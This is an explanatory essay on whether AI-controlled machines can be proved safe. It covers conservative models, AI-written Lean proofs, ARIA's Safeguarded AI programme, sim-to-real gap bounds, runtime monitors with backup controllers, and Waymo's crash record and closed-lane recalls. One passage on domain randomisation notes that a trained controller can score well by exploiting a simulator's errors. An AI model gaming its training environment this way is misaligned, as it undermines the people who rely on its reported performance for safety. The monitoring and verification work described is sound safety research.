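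The reply is that a model doesn't need to be exact if it is conservative. A model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct even if nobody knows the exact temperature. The model must be an overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do and perhaps much more.

This answers the claim that an imperfect model can't support a proof, but cautious assumptions can make a machine less useful. If the braking proof has to cover sprinters, who can run at about 10 metres per second, the robot must start braking when a person is 3.2 metres away instead of 1.07, and it would hardly ever move on a busy pavement. The reply gives a similar example from biology. One could guarantee that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, without simulating a whole body. The same check would reject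 some useful gene therapies.

Someone also has to show that the model is conservative. The reply mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its engineers couldn't model the soft rubber of the bat exactly, so they approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot went on to win 13 of its 29 matches against people. This supports using approximate simulators for training, but a proof would also need a certified limit on the approximation's error, which the reply acknowledges nobody has established.

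Dickson also objects that a proof needs detailed data about the starting state, which nobody will have for something as complicated as a human body. The reply is that only exact predictions need complete data. Each argument is right about some claims. Proving that $x$ stays between 0 and 1 required knowing only that it started there, but proving that it would be below 0.72 at step 8 required measuring its starting value to three decimal places. In a chaotic system, claims like the one about step 8 quickly become unprovable in practice, and only claims that hold throughout an invariant set remain provable.

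Dickson also objects that guarantees will cover only short periods. According to the reply, that can be enough if the system repeatedly proves that a simple backup controller could still take over. Dickson asks, too, how anyone can know that a real machine matches the one in the proof. Cryptography can confirm that a robot is running the verified software, and tamper-proof hardware can also help, but neither can detect physical wear such as smooth tyres.

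The reply concedes that the approach is best suited to areas that scientists understand well and that are "not dominated by chaotic dynamics", such as electricity grids and supply chains, and less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. The 2024 proposal was more ambitious. Its examples included household robots and an AI system that would design ways to stabilise the climate, with proof that they worked.

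Excluding all chaotic systems from proof seems too strict, because the rule $4x(1-x)$ is fully chaotic, yet a one-line proof shows that values starting between 0 and 1 stay there. A conservative model may be enough for a proof if the safety limit lies outside the region that the chaotic motion fills. If the limit cuts through that region, no proof can show that the uncontrolled system will stay within the limit, so engineers have to change the system or settle for a claim about how often it crosses it.

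### Has the difficulty only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that someone who proves a system is safe in a model still has to convince others that the model matches the world, and so has "just moved [the problem] around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong and why.

Moving a problem into a proof's assumptions can still make it easier. The braking proof replaced the question of whether a robot would ever hit anyone, in any encounter, with questions about how slippery the ground gets, how fast people walk, how late the brakes respond and how well the robot measures distance. Engineers can measure each of these separately, and a regulator can dispute any of them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to chess, where the rules are much simpler than a program that plays well.

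The approach helps less when the remaining questions are as hard as the original one. Hatfield-Dodds gives the example of a proposal by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark to require proofs that DNA-making machines produce only sequences that are safe for people. Such proofs would need a model of human biology far beyond current science. Young similarly claims in the abstract that any formal definition of an ambiguous idea such as "harm" must be incomplete. For robots, limits on speed and distance are often good enough substitutes for a full definition of harm, but a robot that obeyed them could still frighten a horse into traffic.

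Omohundro, who is more optimistic about models, replied to Dickson that physicists already have a complete account of the laws that govern everyday events, and that each branch of engineering has formal models linked to those laws. The laws of particle physics may well be complete enough to describe a pavement. But engineers measure the friction of wet leaves instead of deriving it from those laws, and the measurements vary with the leaves. Predicting what happens also requires the starting state, which the laws don't provide.

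### Forty-three million lines of proof

Omohundro also reported a forecast by several experts that by 2026 AI systems would prove theorems as well as people with doctorates. Both sides agreed that verification took a great deal of skilled work, but disagreed about how soon AI would help.

AI has since made proving much faster. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Staff at Axiom, an American AI company, directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of proof in 24 days. They used Lean, a language with a small central program that checks every step. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple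 Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work exposed a problem in one published argument, which the new proof avoids. In early November, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* followed with about 16 million lines covering a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

These proofs greatly weaken the objection that verification takes too much labour. Agents that can check 15,000 pages of group theory could plausibly search for barrier certificates and write the long proofs that a complicated controller needs. At least for the proving, these results also weaken the worry that AI would help only once it was dangerously powerful.

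Dickson's other objections are hardly affected. Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help with proofs and expected the main difficulties to come earlier, in writing the model and the specification. Finite simple groups have an exact definition that no measurement could show to be wrong, but a pavement has no such definition. The agents could prove in Lean that the braking rule keeps $B$ from rising, and the robot would still hit someone if the value of $a$ came from dry paving.

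AI may also help with modelling by suggesting missing assumptions, looking for counterexamples and processing far more measurements than a human team could. But data from real streets must still be collected there, at the speed at which events happen. Undecidability also remains, because it applies to every algorithm, including a very capable AI system.

As proofs become easier to produce, people will have to examine the assumptions more carefully. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", and so wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions. Hatfield-Dodds made a similar point, but as a reason not to expect too much from proofs.

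### ARIA turns to cybersecurity

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice was ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and has £59 million in funding. One of its original aims was to show AI systems controlling physical processes under mathematical guarantees, for example when balancing an electricity grid.

That aim has since become less central. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than expected, so it no longer made sense to pay a team to develop specialised ones. The programme moved £18 million from that work to its general tools for writing and checking proofs. It also stopped "narrowly targeting" the control of physical systems. Dalrymple's reasons included the need to have an effect sooner and the much faster feedback available in software.

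According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency then cancelled a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls or responds to physical processes. Projects from the earlier call, including one on medicine supply chains, continue to their scheduled end. Dalrymple is now the programme's technical adviser and Ammann its director. The programme will end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists open funding for cybersecurity, alongside continuing theoretical work on certificates and on models of uncertain systems.

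ARIA attributed the change to the speed of AI progress, so the change isn't evidence that proofs about physical machines had failed. Ammann still lists robots, aircraft and power grids as later goals. The aim for scientific models, such as climate models, is now to make them easier to check and combine, not to certify a system that acts on its own.

Cybersecurity is an easier place to start because the software to be verified is itself a formal object. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, ran on real machines such as a crewed helicopter and withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. The proofs helped keep attackers out of the helicopter's computers, but they didn't cover how physical disturbances such as gusts of wind might affect the helicopter.

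## Can a guarantee made in simulation be carried over to the real machine?

A proof about a simulated robot can also cover the real one if it includes a large enough margin for the difference between them. Engineers can measure that difference one step at a time by putting the real robot in a state $x$, sending it an action $u$, and comparing its next state with the simulator's prediction.

Write $f$ for the real rule that produces the next state and $\hat f$ for the simulator's version. A *simulation-gap function* $\gamma$ is an upper bound on the difference:

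$$|f(x,u) - \hat f(x,u)| \le \gamma(x,u).$$

An engineer who knows that the simulator's error is at most $\gamma$ per step, even without knowing its cause, can imagine an opponent who pushes the simulated robot by up to $\gamma$ at every step. If the bound is correct, a controller that stays safe whatever the opponent does will also keep the real robot safe.

### How a millimetre grows

Suppose a simulator's next state is never wrong by more than 1 millimetre, and each step multiplies any existing error by at most $a$. The error $e_n$ after $n$ steps, in millimetres, then obeys

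$$e_{n+1} \le a\,e_n + 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_n \le \frac{a^n - 1}{a - 1}$$

if the error starts at zero and $a$ isn't exactly 1. The table shows this bound for three values of $a$.

| Steps | $a = 1.1$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 mm | 10 mm | 6.5 mm |
| 50 | 1.2 m | 50 mm | 9.9 mm |
| 100 | 138 m | 100 mm | just under 10 mm |

With $a = 0.9$, the bound never exceeds $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ millimetres. The simulator is equally accurate in all three columns, so the difference comes entirely from whether the controlled robot shrinks errors or magnifies them. A simulator twice as accurate would halve every figure, but with $a = 1.1$ the bound would return to its old size about seven steps later. A better controller can help far more because it can reduce $a$, as good feedback did for the pole on its cart.

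These figures bound how far the real path can stray from a simulated one, which matters for exact predictions. A safety limit can hold even when errors grow, as it did for the chaotic rule $r\,x(1-x)$ when the multiplier $r$ was slightly wrong. To prove that a limit holds, an engineer only has to show that the gap between simulation and reality can't take the system out of the safe region.

### One number from a real robot

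Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, estimated the gap between simulation and reality as a single number for each of two real robots: a small wheeled robot at the Robotarium, a remotely accessible Georgia Tech laboratory, and a four-legged robot. The model for both consisted of a few equations describing something that drives forwards and turns.

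The researchers sent each robot to a random place, gave it a random command, and recorded how far its next state was from the one the model predicted. They used the largest recorded difference as their estimate of the gap. By the rule of three, 600 independent trials with the wheeled robot gave 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of similar trials would stay within that estimate. With 100 trials, the figure for the four-legged robot was 97%.

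Next, they added random disturbances up to this size to the model and tested controllers on hundreds of simulated obstacle courses. They kept the controllers that would succeed at least 99% of the time in simulation, again with 95% confidence. Without further tuning, these controllers succeeded in all 40 runs on the wheeled robots and all 10 on the four-legged one. This is encouraging, although 40 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%, and 10 with one of up to about 26%.

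The guarantee covers single steps, but a run could last 200 steps. If 0.5% of steps independently exceeded the estimate, about 63% of 200-step runs would include at least one such step. Reducing that share of runs to 1% would take about 60,000 trials instead of 600.

The simulated disturbances were also random, so they tended to cancel out. A hundred pushes of 1 millimetre in random directions typically move a robot about 1 centimetre, but a wheel that always pulls 1 millimetre to the left moves it 10 centimetres over the same number of steps. Both kinds of error are consistent with the same estimate of the gap. For the wheeled robot, the estimate was 0.198 (in units that mix metres and radians), nearly twice the largest movement the model could make in one step. No controller could have withstood disturbances of that size that always pushed in the worst direction.

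### Gaps that vary with the state

A single bound on the gap between the simulator and the real machine has to be large enough for the worst state, even if the simulator is accurate nearly everywhere else. In *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024) introduced the term "simulation-gap function" for a bound that varies with the state and the action. They measured the gap between a few textbook equations and a detailed physics simulator, which they used in place of a real robot.

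Their method samples the states so densely that none is further than $\varepsilon$ from a sample. It then fits a formula $q(x,u)$ that is at least as large as the gap at every sample. To cover the states in between, they assume that the gap and the formula change smoothly, at a combined rate of no more than $L$, which gives

$$\gamma(x,u) = q(x,u) + L\varepsilon.$$

The guarantee is described as 100% correct because it covers every state in the chosen range, not just 99.5% of trials. But part of $L$ is estimated from a finite number of samples, and if the estimate is too low, the guarantee fails.

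In the pendulum example, sampling five times as densely reduced the largest bound on the error in angular velocity from 0.203 to 0.056 radians per second. A controller designed without the margin let the pendulum leave its permitted range in the physics simulator. One designed with the margin kept the pendulum within that range, but from fewer starting states.

A badly chosen formula makes the bound larger than necessary, so *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) replaces the formula with a small neural network. The method keeps the smoothness assumption and was again tested only in simulators. In one test, a robot that can drive in any direction without turning hit an obstacle when the margin was left out, but reached its target when it was included. Collecting the data and training the network took about a day and a half.

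Putting the published values into the paper's formula gives a bound of up to about 31 centimetres per step, roughly as far as the robot can drive along one axis in the 0.3 seconds a step lasts. Nearly two-thirds of the bound is the allowance for unsampled states, which denser sampling would reduce. But even the existing density implies hundreds of millions of combinations of state and action, which would take a real robot years to try at 0.3 seconds each.

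The 2024 method's "100%" guarantee assumed a simulator with no randomness, but real machines respond slightly differently each time. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, tested the method on a small wheeled robot in a simulator with random variation. Of 1,000 runs from the same start, 44 hit an obstacle.

The new method repeats each sampled combination 1,000 times and bounds the gap between the equations and the average simulated next state, assuming a limit on how much the results vary. With this bound as a margin, none of 1,000 runs collided. The formal guarantee, which holds with a probability of about 96%, is weaker than that result because it covers only the average path. If half the runs drifted left into one wall and half right into another, the average path would still go safely down the middle. The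 team left measurements on real machines to future work, so of these four papers only the one by Akella and colleagues has hardware results.

Engineers can also build the margin into the model from the start. In *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) fit a robot's model so that its reachable sets contain the robot's measured behaviour, and they can design the controller at the same time.

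### Where the bounds fail

The smoothness assumption fails when a robot touches something. A wheel 1 millimetre from a kerb rolls freely, but a wheel pressed against the kerb stops or climbs. If none of the samples involves the kerb, the estimate of $L$ will be too low, and the bound will be wrong just where the robot might tip over.

A confidence level applies only to trials like those in the sample. If hard turns at full speed make up 0.4% of the random trials, the simulator could be wrong about all of them without violating a 99.5% guarantee. A controller that used such turns to avoid pedestrians would then rely on the simulator in the cases where it was wrong.

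Conditions can also change after the gap is measured, so a measurement made on dry paving doesn't cover wet leaves. One response is *conformal prediction*, which uses a model's past errors to set the size of a region that should contain the true outcome with a chosen probability. The standard version assumes that conditions stay the same. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version that enlarges the region to allow for a difference between simulation and deployment, as long as the difference stays below a known limit. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, use a similar correction to calculate reachable sets. Someone still has to find the limit, which for a robot that travels on pavements means knowing how much their condition will change by next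 winter.

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) avoids that assumption by adjusting the region as the machine runs. The method makes the next region larger when the outcome falls outside the current one, and slightly smaller when it falls inside. In two case studies on predicting racing-car collisions, this achieved the promised coverage where other methods did not.

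But the guarantee covers only the long-run average miss rate. With a target of 5% and a typical adjustment rate of 0.01, the theorem allows a miss rate of nearly 15% after 1,000 predictions and 6% after 10,000. The misses could also all occur in the few seconds when a pedestrian is close.

### Training over randomised simulators

Developers often train the controller in many different simulators instead of calculating a gap, hoping that it will also cope with the real world. In this method, called *domain randomisation*, a program picks new values for things like friction, weight and sensor noise at the start of each training run. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that a controller can score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors. Domain randomisation makes this harder, because a trick that works at only one value of friction will fail in most of the training runs.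 The controller can still exploit a flaw that all the simulators share, such as feet that touch the ground at single points.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved that domain randomization can work without any real-world data. Their ideal controller has a memory, so it can work out from its first few moves which simulator its surroundings resemble and act accordingly. Under certain conditions, its expected total reward in the real world is close to the best possible.

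Those conditions exclude many of the cases that matter for safety. The theorem assumes that one of the simulators matches the real world exactly. It also assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other within a limited average time, so no mistake is permanent. Chen and colleagues show that without this second assumption the controller can do about as badly as possible. For example, a robot may hit someone while learning that the pavement is icy.

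Maximising expected reward can also select a dangerous controller. Suppose training covers 100 equally likely levels of friction. A cautious controller scores 98 on all of them. A bolder one that brakes later scores 100 on 99 of them but crashes on the slipperiest, scoring zero. Its average is 99, so training will select it. If the real pavement is as slippery as that last level, the controller will crash there too.

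Developers can use real measurements to choose which simulators to train on. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) proves that, with enough data, one such method converges on the true physical values. The proof again assumes that some setting of the simulator matches reality. If the real brakes fade as they heat up and the simulated ones never do, no setting matches, and more data will only identify the closest setting. Randomised training can therefore make a controller more robust, but a safety guarantee would have to come from something else.

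### A backup that can still recover

Engineers can also check the machine while it runs. A *runtime monitor* tracks the machine's state and switches to a backup controller when necessary. In the *simplex* design, the backup is simple enough to verify, and the complex controller may act only while the backup could still bring the machine back to a safe state.

F-16 fighter jets already carry a system of this kind, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected that the jet was about to crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

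The monitor must not wait until the machine breaks a safety limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The monitor therefore needs the set $R$ of *recoverable* states, from which the backup can keep the machine safe from then on. Before each action, it checks what would happen if the complex controller acted for one more interval and the backup then took over. With a simulation-gap function, it allows the action $u$ only if

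$$\text{every state within } \gamma(x,u) \text{ of } \hat f(x,u) \text{ is in } R.$$

If the machine starts in $R$ and the bound is correct, it never leaves $R$.

The delivery robot's emergency braking would work as a backup. At 1.5 metres per second on dry paving, the robot had to start braking when an approaching person was 1.07 metres away. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot and the person can get 30 centimetres closer between checks, so it has to switch to braking when they are 1.37 metres apart. A gap of 5 centimetres raises that to 1.42 metres.

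The complex controller can be a neural network with billions of parameters, because the proof doesn't depend on how it works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can update the controller without repeating the proof. The monitor largely avoids the problem of chaos, because it has to predict only one interval ahead.

But $R$ comes from a model of the machine, and the guarantee is invalid if the machine differs too much from that model. The monitor and the backup also have to work correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the monitor uses the same camera as the controller and that camera misses a pedestrian, the monitor won't intervene.

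A cautious estimate of $R$ is safe but makes the backup take over too often. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to find the largest estimate they can prove safe. They first find a core region in which the backup provably shrinks the distance between neighbouring paths, as in the $a = 0.9$ column above. They then calculate reachable sets to find surrounding states from which the robot will safely enter the core, and add those states to the estimate.

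Their monitor can also choose among several backups. On a real wheeled robot, it successfully guarded a controller trained by imitation, taking an average of 0.028 milliseconds per decision. The team still needed a detailed simulator to study how far ahead the monitor had to look under realistic conditions, which the equations behind the proof had left out.

### A learned controller on a real four-legged robot

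*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) uses a similar design to let a neural network learn on a real four-legged robot. The network controls the robot while its state stays well inside the safety limits. When the state reaches the edge of this inner region, a backup controller based on the robot's physics takes over and brings the state back inside. The buffer between the inner region and the actual limits allows for delays in the computer and the motors. The network also learns from the backup's recoveries.

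Each time the backup takes over, it updates its model from the latest sensor readings and calculates a new control rule. The proof that it works assumes the model's error stays below a set bound. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this won't always be true in unpredictable surroundings, so they added a mechanism that estimates the error as the robot moves and tries to compensate for it.

In the indoor tests, the robot stayed safe while the network learned. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, the network could keep the robot safe with the backup switched off. With the backup on, the robot withstood combinations of kicks, pushes, communication faults, random changes to its commands and a weight of about 4 pounds dropped on its back. These tests don't show how often the robot would fail under such disturbances.

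For comparison, the team tested a controller trained in simulation with randomised friction and delays, and it did not keep the real robot safe. This was a hard test, because the controller had been trained at a target speed of 0.6 metres per second and was tested at 0.35.

The team also ran a simulated course with uneven ground and unexpected ice. Two earlier designs with backups failed, one by falling and the other by colliding. The new backup alone completed the course in 55.5 seconds, and adding the learned controller reduced the time to 45.3 seconds. A backup's reliability is evidently limited by the accuracy of its model of the ground, and a learned controller can improve performance without being responsible for safety.

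### When there is no safe fallback

A delivery robot on a pavement can usually stop safely, but a drone can't safely stop its motors in mid-air, and a two-legged robot can't safely freeze in mid-stride. If engineers can't find a backup they can verify, $R$ is empty as far as they know, and a strict monitor would never let the complex controller act.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to use a backup controller without verifying it in advance. A monitor checks the backup's proposed commands during operation, and if the check fails or takes too long, the machine follows the last plan that passed. In one case study, this provably prevents collisions within groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks steering them occasionally produce unsafe commands. The machine still needs a safe plan at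 the start, and the proof depends on the model used for checking.

Another option is to learn which states are recoverable. *RAYA* (2026) describes a small drone that uses a neural network for this. Its developers flew it through moving air, with either a partial loss of motor power or aerodynamics that didn't match its model. It completed all ten missions, while three other controllers completed none. In one flight it touched the floor, recovered and carried on, which is a good result for a small drone, but a heavier one might not have survived the contact. The network also only estimates which states are recoverable and doesn't prove it, so the developers could claim at most a failure rate, and ten flights are little evidence for one.

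Designers can sometimes keep the machine out of places where it has no fallback. A delivery robot can't safely stop halfway across a road, and crossing an 8-metre road at 1.5 metres per second takes more than five seconds. Its monitor therefore has to decide at the kerb, where stopping is still safe, and let the robot go only if it can get all the way across. That requires an assumption about the traffic, such as that vehicles will stop at a red light, and a reliable reading of the robot's own signal. The robot in Tallinn entered the crossing against a red light, so a monitor that relied on the same reading of the signal would have let it go.

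## What do track tests and public operation add?

Proofs and monitors protect a machine only against dangers that their models include. Developers discover what the models omit by running the real machine, first where it can hurt few people and later on public streets. Driverless cars are the best example, because Waymo's fleet has driven far enough for its crash rate to be statistically meaningful.

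### From the track to the street

On a closed track, the real sensors, computer, brakes and tyres have to work together. Waymo (2020) described using a track to recreate scenarios that its cars had already completed in simulation. This is a good way to look for false confidence, where a car succeeds in simulation but fails in reality.

Track tests can also supply scenarios for simulation. Waymo (2022) described staging scenarios at its 113-acre test site and recording them so that engineers could reproduce them in simulation. In one, a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd into the car's path. Waymo based this scenario partly on records of serious collisions and partly on crowds it had observed in San Francisco.

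Track tests don't endanger the public, but they are slow. If a crew needs ten minutes to reset a scenario, it can run 48 tests in an eight-hour day. Even if the car passes all of them, its failure rate in that scenario could still be about 1 in 16. Testers also have to think of each scenario themselves, and the people who stand in for pedestrians follow instructions, which real pedestrians don't.

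In *silent running*, often called *shadow mode*, a person drives on public roads while the software receives the live sensor readings and computes what it would do. Engineers then study where the software and the driver disagreed, which may reveal a van that the software didn't detect or a strange junction that nobody had simulated. The method mainly requires equipment and time to sort through the disagreements. It adds almost no risk because the software doesn't control the car.

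For the same reason, silent running isn't a closed loop. Suppose the software would have braked at 3 metres per second squared, but the driver kept a constant speed. After one second, the real car is 1.5 metres ahead of where the software would have put it, and after three seconds it is 13.5 metres ahead. By then the recording has little to do with what would have happened if the software had been driving, so silent running can test single decisions but not the combined effect of a series of them.

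In *supervised driving*, the software drives and a trained specialist takes over if something looks wrong. Other road users now react to the software's choices, including in ways that no simulated driver would. But whenever the specialist takes over, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the software would have braked for a pedestrian half a second later. Engineers can simulate what would have happened, but the answer then depends on the simulator again.

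Supervising a million miles of test driving at an average of 25 miles per hour takes 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of work for one person. Testing on public roads also exposes people to risk who never agreed to take part, and supervisors can stop paying attention when they rarely have to intervene. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a supervisor at the wheel struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

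The last stage is to test the cars without a specialist to take over. Companies usually do this in steps. Waymo (2024) planned to let employees ride first when it removed specialists from its cars on freeways. Guests of employees followed, and in November 2025 the company opened freeway rides to some paying customers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles. According to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025), the tests with employees and guests had lasted more than a year.

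Starting with employees limits the risk to passengers, but the people in nearby cars haven't agreed to the test. Small stages also often miss rare mistakes. If a fleet drives 3 million freeway miles without making a certain mistake, the mistake could still happen once every million miles. At that rate, a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drove 50 freeway miles a day would make it about every five days.

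### 82% fewer injury crashes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026), a difference of 841 crashes (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers, or 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles. The gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists, according to Loupia (*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026).

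With 185 crashes, random variation alone gives the reduction a range of only about 79% to 85%. The human benchmark adds more uncertainty, because nobody observed human drivers on the same routes.

In an earlier study, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, compared the crashes that Waymo had to report to the federal regulator over 7.1 million miles with published crash rates for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that the comparison included corrections for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. People often settle minor crashes without calling the police, so human drivers would look too safe without the last correction, or too dangerous if it were too large.

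The result also depends on which crashes are counted. Over those 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate was 80% lower for crashes with any reported injury but 55% lower for crashes reported to the police, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

An error in the benchmark would eliminate Waymo's advantage only if human drivers actually had fewer than a fifth of the injury crashes that Waymo's method estimates for them.

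Another objection is that some human drivers have old cars without automatic emergency braking, so a new car might do better whoever is driving. Di Lillo and colleagues, some of whom work at Waymo, tested this using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than all human-driven cars. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with only recent models that have modern safety features, so newer cars explain very little of the difference.

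The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, found in its own study of about 50 million miles that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That 68% reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82%, but the two studies cover different miles and probably count different kinds of crash.

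Some critics also doubt the IIHS result. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. That is a good reason to distrust the exact percentage, but comparisons based on regulators' reports and on insurance claims have different weaknesses, and both favour Waymo by a wide margin.

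Results can also differ widely between places, which an overall figure does not show. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to the IIHS figure. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) reports a study that found the largest advantage over human drivers in Phoenix.

An overall crash rate can also hide differences between kinds of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers. If all crashes together fall by 82% but one kind doesn't fall at all, that kind's share of the total becomes more than five times as large. Engineers would then know which kind to investigate.

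Even 271 million miles is too few to compare death rates, because at the American average only about three people would die in that many miles.

Despite these doubts, the record supports a claim about rates that simulated mileage alone could not. Waymo's cars encountered real streets, pedestrians and weather, with the frequency of each set by actual driving.

### Twenty-four closed lanes

The same cars kept driving into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. The table combines Waymo's reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, with the measures Waymo took after each group of incidents in 2026.

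| Dates | Cars entering closed lanes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, updates the software and resumes on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Waymo updates the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3, in the San Francisco Bay Area | California bans driverless freeway trips, and Waymo stops them nationwide |

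In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp-closure signs, and in the Bay Area in May, they drove between the cones that marked the closure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The June update addressed both causes and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

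The day after the three incidents in November, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November. It called the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that they had continued after the spring corrections, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* counts this as the second halt to freeway rides in the state that year.

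On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. The second concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

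The ban is consistent with the 82% figure because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, so the incidents couldn't affect a count of injury crashes. California was enforcing something closer to a limit, which is that cars must not drive at speed where people are working on the road. Waymo's cars broke this limit at least 24 times while their injury rate stayed far below that of human drivers.

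The 24 harmless entries also don't show that entering a closed lane is fairly safe. If they were independent, they would be compatible with a collision risk of up to about 12% per entry. They clearly weren't independent, since 16 of them happened on just four days, so the true risk could be higher. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but cars in a fleet run nearly the same software, so a layout that confuses one is likely to confuse the others. A fault that seems tolerable on average could therefore put seven cars among the same road workers in one night.

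### Had Waymo simulated the closures?

Public sources don't show whether Waymo had simulated closed freeway lanes before its cars drove into them. Shortly before the freeway launch, Waymo engineer Pierre Kreitmann said that critical events are rarer on freeways, so there are fewer chances to see how the software handles them. The company had therefore added track tests and simulation, according to CleanTechnica's *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway* (2025). Waymo's launch announcement, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025), cites millions of freeway miles and "comprehensive testing" but doesn't mention simulation or construction zones. Waymo's July recall report doesn't discuss simulation either.

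Waymo, with its resources, has probably simulated a row of traffic cones, but such a test could have failed to help for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The simulated closures may have been too tidy, with every cone upright and every sign in place, in which case Waymo needs more varied scenarios. The simulated cones may have been easier for the software to recognise than real ones, in which case Waymo needs a better model of the sensors. Or the closures may have been realistic but lacked the other hazards that drew the real cars towards the closed lane, in which case each part of the test could have been accurate and only the combination missing.

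Alternatively, the simulator may have predicted failures that Waymo thought rare enough to accept. In that case the simulator was right, and the mistake was in deciding what counted as a pass.

The later incidents are more informative because Waymo already knew exactly what had gone wrong in April and May, and had recordings of real failures to rebuild in a simulator. It then released an update, but the cars entered closed lanes at least eight more times in the autumn. Whatever tests Waymo ran on the update didn't prevent this. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson describing the November recalls as "standard steps" in validating and refining the technology.

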